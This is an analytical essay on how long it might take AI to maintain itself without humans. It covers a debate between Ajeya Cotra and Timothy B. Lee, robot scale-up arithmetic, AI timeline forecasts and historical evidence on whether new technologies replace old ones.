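Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about both delays. Their 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, was about self-sufficient AI, which would have enough chips, power stations, mines, factories and robots to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died.

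Cotra had proposed this milestone in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because people could no longer agree on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) meant. To meet it, the AI would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips, put up buildings and repair the power grid. It would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran out.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
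| Within 5 years | Possible | – |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | – |
| Within 20 years | – | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | – | 10–20% |

Lee's main reason is that physical products take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects a combination of reliability, the labour needed for repairs and low profits.

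The example shows that a robot can work well and still spread slowly. But there isn't much money in delivering lunch, so the example is a weak guide to how fast a robot that could do hundreds of different jobs would spread. The interviewer, Clara Collier, similarly said that the incentive to automate a chip factory is far stronger.

Lee's argument about repairs is better. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week, nobody will buy the robot, however clever it is.

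Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, as she believes it did with driverless cars. Tests in which people and AI controlled the same robot arm support her, at least for simple tasks. But better control can only partly make up for a worn-out motor, so she could be right about why today's robots fail and still underestimate how long it will take to build durable ones.

They also disagree about what kind of robot will do the work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots, for the same reason that general-purpose AI took over so many mental tasks. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but coding, conversation and essay writing came at about the same time, from models trained on a very broad mix of text. Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper and more durable. A machine bolted to a factory floor might do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, while a person brings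 it boxes of parts and fixes it when it breaks.

If Lee is right about this, the age of robots could come decades before self-sufficient AI. Machines that did 95 per cent of every manual job would be doing most physical work, even if everything would stop without people to do the rest. His median of 50 years is for self-sufficient AI, not for the age of robots.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

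Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault, and much of this is not in any textbook.

Cotra had two answers. Companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AI may have become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

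Lee wasn't sure about the profits. He assumed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine work, so replacing the remaining people would save some salaries without making the factories much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that this would be profitable, but wondered whether the hard part was the physical work or passing on the experts' knowledge.

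Cotra's argument about profit works well for chip factories but, as Collier pointed out, less well for the thousands of suppliers behind them. Few companies would train an AI just to make one obscure valve. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do such jobs, so her forecast depends on these robots even where the obstacle seems to be knowledge.

She also doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's use of new abilities by more than a couple of years. AI companies like new technology, and they could buy or replace suppliers that were slow to automate. Brooks is much more pessimistic about adoption in general. He notes that Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991 but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012, and says that hardware takes even longer than software. Microsoft sold a rival to Linux, so it had an unusually good reason to wait.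 But Cotra's AI would also need mines and power stations, which are not much like software companies.

Cotra's forecast also includes a route without humanoids. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agreed that a smart enough AI would probably find a technology like this, but he thought it could take decades.

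### Which delay they disagree about

Cotra and Lee disagree less about the scale-up than their forecasts suggest. Lee thought going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Subtracting that from his median of 50 years leaves 30 to 40 years for inventing the prototype and solving everything else. This rough calculation suggests that most of Lee's delay comes before mass production starts.

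In Cotra's forecast, both delays have to fit into ten years. That would be very hard if they came one after the other, and she says her forecast relies on companies automating software and physical work in parallel. She also counts the humanoids already in production as a start, which makes the ten years easier to meet. If their bodies are nearly good enough, the scale-up has begun, and the robots only need better minds.

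### AI that directs human workers

As Davidson and Hadshar describe it, the industrial explosion begins with people doing physical work on AI's instructions. Cotra asked Lee whether he would expect a weaker milestone much sooner, in which a thousand people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras do unskilled work for an otherwise independent population of AIs.

Lee said yes, by a decade or more, but he thought the AIs would need tens of millions of people. The jobs are too scattered for a thousand people to do. If the AIs need material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing nearly all of this, with a few thousand people helping, but Lee didn't think that would be enough.

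Lee is more convincing on how many people are needed. If robots do 99 per cent of a job at a million sites, somebody still has to be within reach of every site. One person could look after several nearby sites, but a thousand people would have to cover a thousand sites each.

Lee estimated that this arrangement could last a decade or longer. It would need people's consent or some way to force them, and Lee hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

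### What each would take as evidence

Cotra wants to see how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers are making. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years, she would expect self-sufficient AI to take longer, at least by the robot route. She also suggests tracking how many people it takes to keep AI running, which she guesses is now tens of millions.

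Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. If their numbers grew rapidly, he would conclude that he was wrong even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra and Lee would interpret a boom in specialised robots differently. Cotra would count it as progress if it reduced the number of people that AI production needs. Lee already expects such a boom, and if it came without many humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Counting the people still needed is the better test of self-sufficiency, since it would work whichever kind of robot succeeded. But nobody has done that count yet, and humanoid sales figures are much easier to find.

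### Cotra's ladder of milestones

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided automation into three milestones: adequacy, parity and supremacy. She defined them by what would happen to a sector's output if all its people, or all its AI, suddenly disappeared.

| Milestone | Test | Cotra's guess for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines still produce something | Within a couple of years, if not already |
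| Parity | Losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people | Another couple of years |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | Within another year |

Suppose a factory makes 100 motors a day. It could make 5 without people and 20 without AI, so it has reached adequacy but not parity. If it could later make 60 without people and 10 without AI, it has reached parity. It reaches supremacy when it could make more than 100 without people, because people now slow production.

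No major industry has reached even adequacy, according to Cotra. Tractors and harvesters multiply what farmers can grow, but they would sit idle without farmers. Adequacy may also be hard to notice, because nobody would hand an entire industry to machines that could only just keep it going.

She applied the same tests to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power stations. AI that reached adequacy there would be close to self-sufficient. She expects this to happen after AI reaches supremacy in AI research, because the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining work would be deploying AI in enough places and making enough robots and other machinery for it to control.

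If AI can learn physical skills so easily, the robotics lag is short. But the scale-up consists entirely of making enough robots, and Cotra doesn't work out in her post how long that would take.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose that manufacturers have built 10,000 humanoids that can do most manual jobs, and that the world needs 100 million. That is a ten-thousandfold increase:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = 13.3 doublings

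The time this takes depends almost entirely on the robot doubling time.

| Robot doubling time | Time to reach 100 million | Date, starting in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Five months | 5.5 years | 2035 |
| One year, halving after every three doublings | 5.7 years | 2035 |
| One year | 13.3 years | 2043 |
| Six years | 80 years | About 2110 |

Davidson and Hadshar settled on an estimate of one year for the number of robots to double, or five months without the cost of factories. The world's robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* uses records of what industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy with free labour could copy itself, and also arrives at about one year.

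The number of robots would have to double every 9 to 18 months to reach 100 million in Lee's 10 to 20 years. So a sceptic about self-sufficient AI and two believers in an industrial explosion expect a similar scale-up once capable robots exist.

The five-month row is very optimistic. During the Second World War, American production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, doubling every five and a half months. But the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build. Robot makers would have to keep up a slightly faster pace for five and a half years. American production of fighter planes is probably a fairer comparison, since planes are complicated machines. That production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months.

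Factories also take time to build before the doubling can start. Epoch AI found that a new one takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. The world makes too few precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought all of it.

Epoch AI considered what would happen if demand for humanoids jumped at the end of 2027. It thought manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. If production started at the lower range and doubled every year, there would be 100 million humanoids by about 2035 or 2036. This assumes that ordinary people manage the factories and that robots don't help to build them, so production may grow faster if AI has already automated most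 thinking.

Breakdowns would add little to these times. Suppose each robot works for a week and then spends a week being repaired. Half would always be out of action, so the world would need 200 million robots instead of 100 million, which is only one more doubling. The repairs would be a bigger problem. There would be 100 million every week, and if a technician could do ten a week, the robots would need 10 million technicians. So until robots can repair one another, Lee's worry about repairs is mostly about cost and labour.

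Even 100 million robots wouldn't do most of the world's physical work, since billions of people do physical work. Reaching a billion robots would take another 3.3 doublings. Those doublings would take about two months if the doubling time has been halving all along, but 20 years if it has stayed at six years.

### Short and long forecasts for superintelligence

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 357 people have estimated the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence. Their median in mid-2026 was 28 months, with a range from 8 months to almost ten years. Another Metaculus forecast had a median date of September 2027 for weak AGI. Adding 28 months to that date would put superintelligence at about the start of 2030.

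Robots would not multiply fast enough to keep up with that at any of the doubling times in the table. If 10,000 capable robots existed on the day of weak AGI, 28 months later there would be about 490,000 with a five-month doubling time and 51,000 with a one-year doubling time. People would still be doing nearly all the physical work when superintelligence arrived. After almost ten years, the long end of the range, there would be more than 100 million robots with a five-month doubling time and about 9 million with a one-year doubling time.

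Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* allows for a longer gap. It estimates the time between AGI and an AI that, with its own labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. It gives a 25 per cent chance that this will take less than two years, a 50 per cent chance of less than ten, and a 75 per cent chance of less than 50. Ten years would be long enough to build 100 million robots if the doubling time for robots was five months or kept halving, but not if it stayed at one year. Kurzweil's 16 years between human-level AI and the Singularity would be long enough in all three cases.

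Forecasts of slower AI progress are harder to interpret, because slower progress could also delay capable robots. Suppose machines don't surpass people at every task until 2047. If capable robots arrive in 2030 and their number doubles every year, there will be 100 million of them by 2043, and Moravec was right about the order. But if robots need that same advance in AI before they can do most manual jobs, they won't number 100 million until 2060. Slow AI progress therefore supports Moravec's order only if fairly simple minds can control capable robots.

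Most of the recent forecast changes concern thinking alone. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about a dozen researchers and forecasters, and finds that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved his median for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. If forecasts for robots haven't moved as much, these changes lengthen the expected robotics lag.

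### What AI researchers said about tasks and jobs

The robotics lag is hard to measure by comparing surveys that ask about all work with surveys that ask only about mental work, because the wording of the question has a large effect on the answers.

In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As of early 2026, this was still the most recent large survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

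| Question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task (50% chance) | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (50% chance) | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments and fine-tune a language model. Both are computer tasks, and 2028 is decades before the date for every task. But that later date covers the hardest mental work as well as the hardest physical work, so the difference doesn't measure the robotics lag either.

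*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations by arguing that, for labour to be fully automated, people must be able to build the machines and companies must adopt them. This explanation doesn't fit the survey question, which, according to AI Impacts, asked when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them.

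Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do almost every job once they are cheap enough, and making them cheap is unlikely to take 69 years. The researchers probably answered differently because the word "occupation", unlike "task", brings to mind a whole person with responsibilities. The forecast date for automating occupations also moved by 48 years between two surveys a year apart, which suggests that few people had a firm opinion about it.

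Even the 2047 date is inexact. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half estimated the chance after 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, it later recommended combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individual opinions differ.

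### Forecasts for mental work only

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that deliberately excluded physical work. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can cost up to five times as much as the human labour and still qualify.

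The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, so the experts' overall median would be later, perhaps in the late 2050s.

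Experts in 2026 gave a later date for mental work alone than researchers in 2023 gave for every task, mental and physical. The two dates are inconsistent, because a machine that outperforms people at every task also outperforms them at mental work. The surveys had different respondents, and the newer one also required most of the panel to agree.

The same name can also stand for different milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" covered all tasks in the 2023 survey, but it covers only cognitive tasks in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Participants in that forecast, whom the project describes as having fairly aggressive timelines, gave a median of 2030, 17 years earlier than the survey's 2047. The gap could come from leaving out physical work, from asking people with shorter timelines, or from two more years of AI progress.

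### Metaculus with and without a robot

Metaculus provides a better comparison, because its users have forecast general AI both with and without a robotics requirement.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Mid-2026 forecast | Range in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, no robot needed | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI, including robotics | July 2032 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
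| Time between the two | 57 months | 38 months | – |

About 1,800 people contributed to the mid-2026 forecast for weakly general AI, and 1,900 to the forecast for general AI. The earlier dates come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, at a time when 1,523 people had answered that question. Since then, the forecast for weakly general AI has moved by less than two months, while the forecast for general AI has moved by more than twenty months. This suggests that forecasters expect the gap to close because robots, or something else the general AI question requires, will arrive sooner than they used to think.

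The two questions differ in more than robotics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the general question from another forecasting site, gives the full conditions. They include a two-hour conversation test with text, images and sound, in which judges try to identify the machine. The robotics condition requires the system to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable mechanical arms or hands.

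That is a hard task, but a system that can do it might still be unable to repair a roof or load a dishwasher. One such system is also enough to satisfy the question, so the forecast leaves out the scale-up. The 38 months are therefore a forecast of the time until an impressive demonstration, and the robotics lag as defined here could be much longer.

Smaller groups have forecast the robots themselves. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. In *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), only 23 people took part, and they expected 3.47 million household humanoids to be sold before 2031. That is roughly what Epoch AI thought factories could produce after a jump in demand, but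 about five doublings short of 100 million.

A group of 92 Metaculus users forecast a 0.5 per cent chance of Hanson's order, in which someone uploads a human mind before AGI arrives.

They don't seem to expect an immediate industrial explosion either. The median forecast from 35 forecasters was that the world economy would be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI, a rate that would double output in about ten years. This would be extraordinary by today's standards, but far slower than the growth of a robot population that doubles every year. Both growth rates could still hold for a while, because 10,000 robots that doubled every year would number only 320,000 after five years, too few to have much effect on the world economy.

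## Whether a new technological age replaces the old one

Moravec's sequence requires the age of robots to end, but timelines only cover when an age might begin. In his forecast, the age of robots ends when the robots eventually turn into computing matter. If machine minds continue to need robots, the two ages will overlap however late the age of mind starts.

Nobody has seen either age from beginning to end, so the best evidence comes from older technologies. Kurzweil's six epochs are too broad to show what happens to a particular kind of machine.

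### Growth modes that add up

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a formula to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He treated the world economy as a sum of "growth modes", each doubling at its own steady pace:

Y(t) = A₁ × 2^(t ÷ T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t ÷ T₂) + …

Y is total output in year t, A is the size of a mode in year zero, and T is its doubling time. With four modes, the formula fits the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8 per cent.

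| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. It seems to exist only because the change from farming to industry took longer than it would in a simple sum of the two.

In an invented example of how a faster mode takes over, the old mode starts at 512 units of output and doubles every 20 years, while the new one starts at 1 unit and doubles every two years.

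| Year | Old mode | New mode | New mode's share | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1 | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 724 | 32 | 4% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% | 22% |
| 30 | 1,448 | 32,768 | 96% | 40% |
| 40 | 2,048 | 1,048,576 | 99.8% | 41% |

The new mode begins in year 0, but for a decade an economist looking only at total growth would hardly notice it. It becomes dominant in year 20. Growth is mixed, with the new mode producing between 10 and 90 per cent of output, from about year 13 to year 27. The old mode never ends, and in year 40 it produces four times as much as at the start, although it is only 0.2 per cent of the economy.

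Hanson thought a real growth mode could also exist long before it affected total growth. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

But the formula can't show that old modes survive, because it has no way for a mode to end. Hanson fitted it to total output, not to separate records of what hunters and farmers produced. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that foraging societies did persist until quite recently in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia, and throughout Australia and the Arctic. But farmers took over much of their land, and a formula that simply adds the modes together leaves this out.

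### Modes that help or hinder each other

Hanson preferred a second formula, in which the modes can affect each other:

Y = (X₁^a + X₂^a)^(1 ÷ a)

X₁ and X₂ are the two modes. If a is 1, the formula is the simple sum again. If a is higher, the modes interfere with each other, and if it is lower, they help each other. If hunting and farming could each produce 100 units alone, Hanson's estimate of 2.4 for a gives 133 units for the two together instead of 200. This makes sense, since hunting and farming competed for land and labour.

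For farming and industry, his estimate is 0.094, and the same calculation gives about 160,000 units. That is too large to be a literal measure of the benefit of combining farms and factories, by a wide margin. But the direction is reasonable, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

The change from one growth mode to the next is more gradual when the two help each other. By Hanson's estimates, farming's weight in total growth rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, which is less than three doublings of the farming economy. The same change takes industry about 430 years, but that is nearly 70 doublings at industry's pace of one every 6.3 years.

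The date when industry becomes dominant also depends on the formula. Industry overtakes the older economy in 1903 with the simple sum, in 2020 with the second formula, and in about 2060 if the second formula uses only data up to 1900. Since these dates differ by more than a century, economists are unlikely to date the dominance of machine minds precisely.

Hanson later compared his model with archaeological evidence in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias. He interpreted the model as predicting that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed 5,000 years ago. He cited a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later farming villages. The settlement supports a gradual start, but it does not fit easily with his own estimates, which put most of the change within a few thousand years.

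There may be no separate modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = s × Y^0.55

Here s is a constant. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so by this rule the next doubling would take about 13 years and the one after that about nine. In the full model, which also includes random shocks and depreciation, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, but he thinks the result shows that steady growth is less secure than it looks.

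On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a nearly straight line. If he is right, the boundaries between economic ages depend partly on where historians choose to draw them. World output alone can't settle this, so it helps to look at what happened to particular technologies.

### Horses in the age of engines

The historian David Edgerton thinks people pay too much attention to when technologies are invented and too little to how long they stay in use. His publisher, Profile Books, contrasts his work with histories that divide the past into ages of electrification, motorisation and computerisation.

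Edgerton (2008) gives the example of the horse in *The Shock of the Old*. At the beginning of 1945, the German army had 1.2 million horses, and each infantry division had needed about 5,000 to move. The same army was firing V-2 rockets. Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, reports Edgerton's estimate that all the V-2s together had less destructive power than a single British air raid on a city.

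Railways increased the demand for horses. Trains carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to take them from the station to the customer. In 1924, Britain's largest railway company had 10,000 locomotives, 10,000 horses and just over 1,000 motor vehicles.

The number of horses on American farms rose from 11 million in 1880 to more than 21 million in 1915, because the new farm machinery needed horses to pull it. By the mid-1930s the number had fallen back to 11 million. The rise up to 1915 was a poor guide to how many horses farms would need even a few years later.

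In strategy+business' *Technology and Its Discontents*, Edgerton says that there are "very, very many new things under the sun" and that he wants to celebrate rapid change. His evidence shows that an old technology can stay in heavy use long after a new one appears, but not that it will be used forever.

### Wood, coal and oil

Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science, goes further and argues that new sources of energy often increase the use of old ones. He writes in *More and More and More* that people now burn about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago. The world went on to burn more wood, coal and oil, even though coal was supposed to have replaced wood, and oil to have replaced coal.

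One reason is that each fuel helps to produce the others. Coal miners, for example, needed timber to hold up their tunnels. In CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025), Fressoz says that British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of it a year in the early twentieth century. That is about as much wood as the whole country had burned as firewood a century earlier (3.6 million cubic metres).

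Later, oil made wood and coal easier to produce. *The Myth of Clean Energy* (Jackson, 2025) cites Fressoz's figures of 2 to 3 litres of diesel for each cubic metre of wood and 1 to 2.5 litres for each tonne of surface-mined coal.

Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) explains that wood and coal seem to be disappearing when historians plot each fuel's percentage of total energy, but not when they plot the amounts. World population has roughly quadrupled in the past century, so the average person burns less wood even though the total burned has tripled.

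Jackson expects some readers to object to the way Fressoz counts materials used in production. The objection is fair, because a car can't necessarily run on coal just because coal was burned to make its steel. Fressoz's examples show that industries depend on one another, but one fuel can still replace another for a particular job.

Tooze, in *The trouble with transitioning*, agrees with Fressoz about the world as a whole but finds real replacements in particular industries and countries. American transport went from biomass to coal to petrol, and Britain stopped using coal to generate electricity. Some other replacements are less complete than they look. American homes and businesses replaced coal with electricity, gas and oil, but power stations burned more coal to supply that electricity.

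### Technologies that did disappear

Britain had nearly 1.1 million farm horses in 1944 and 147,000 a decade later, according to the London Review of Books, a fall of 87 per cent. Horses had survived alongside steam engines for over a century, but their numbers fell quickly once farmers had machines that could do the same work in the same fields.

Fressoz accepts that some things disappear. Electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete, and diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s. Synthetic fibres have cut the use of sheep's wool by a third since the 1950s. Asbestos declined because governments banned it.

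His favourite exception is whale oil, which people stopped burning for light. Even so, whalers killed three times as many sperm whales in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, because diesel ships made hunting easier and factories found other uses for the oil. He attributes the decline of whaling to a ban rather than to petroleum.

Most of the things on this list that vanished are devices, while most of those that survived are materials. Fressoz says he is less concerned with the replacement of engines than with the persistence of materials. His evidence therefore doesn't show that a particular kind of machine will last.

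A shift in dominance can matter a great deal even when nothing disappears. In the invented example, someone who owned all of the old mode would be nearly three times richer after 30 years, but their share of the economy would have fallen from almost all of it to 4 per cent. Economic historians have good reason to look at shares, since a fuel that supplies a tiny part of a country's energy can't explain much of its growth. But the effect on the climate depends on the total amount burned, as Fressoz points out.

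### What machine minds would still need

Edgerton and Fressoz write about horses and fuel, so applying their history to robots or machine minds is reasoning by analogy. Hanson mentions Moravec and Kurzweil only as people who expect computers to replace most human labour. He treats that replacement as a possible new growth mode, with a doubling time of about two weeks if it speeds up growth as much as earlier modes did. He doesn't give robots and minds separate modes, so his model can't show whether one would replace the other.

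Machine minds need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs. If robots provide these, a larger population of machine minds will need more robots. The closest parallel is the timber in coal mines, which was needed in larger amounts as mining grew.

Better technology could reduce the number of robots that each computer needs, but the total would fall only if this need shrank faster than computing grew. Suppose computers and robots each use 1 gigawatt at first. Computing then grows a thousandfold, while the robot power needed for each gigawatt of computing falls by 99 per cent:

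1,000 gigawatts × 0.01 = 10 gigawatts

The robots now use ten times as much power as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Measured by power use, the age of mind is plainly dominant, even though the age of robots is larger than ever.

Moravec supposes that, in a late stage, robots competing for space will turn themselves into computers and the need for robots will disappear. In Hanson's terms, robots and minds would then be more like hunting and farming, which competed for the same land, than like farming and industry, which helped each other. Minds and robots might support each other earlier, while unused matter and energy are plentiful, and compete later, once they are scarce.

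History has examples of dependence that grew and then weakened. The Pensive Quill (2025) quotes Fressoz's view that wood and coal depended on each other more and more during the 1800s, and that this dependence only really began to weaken after about 1950. Farm horses are a more dramatic example, since machinery first increased the need for them and then removed it.

When horses disappeared from farms, tractors took over the ploughing. If the analogy with robots holds, robots with arms and wheels could disappear while other machines took over mining, power generation and repair. Moravec expected physical work to continue on a very fine scale, so by the definition used here, the age of robots would not end.
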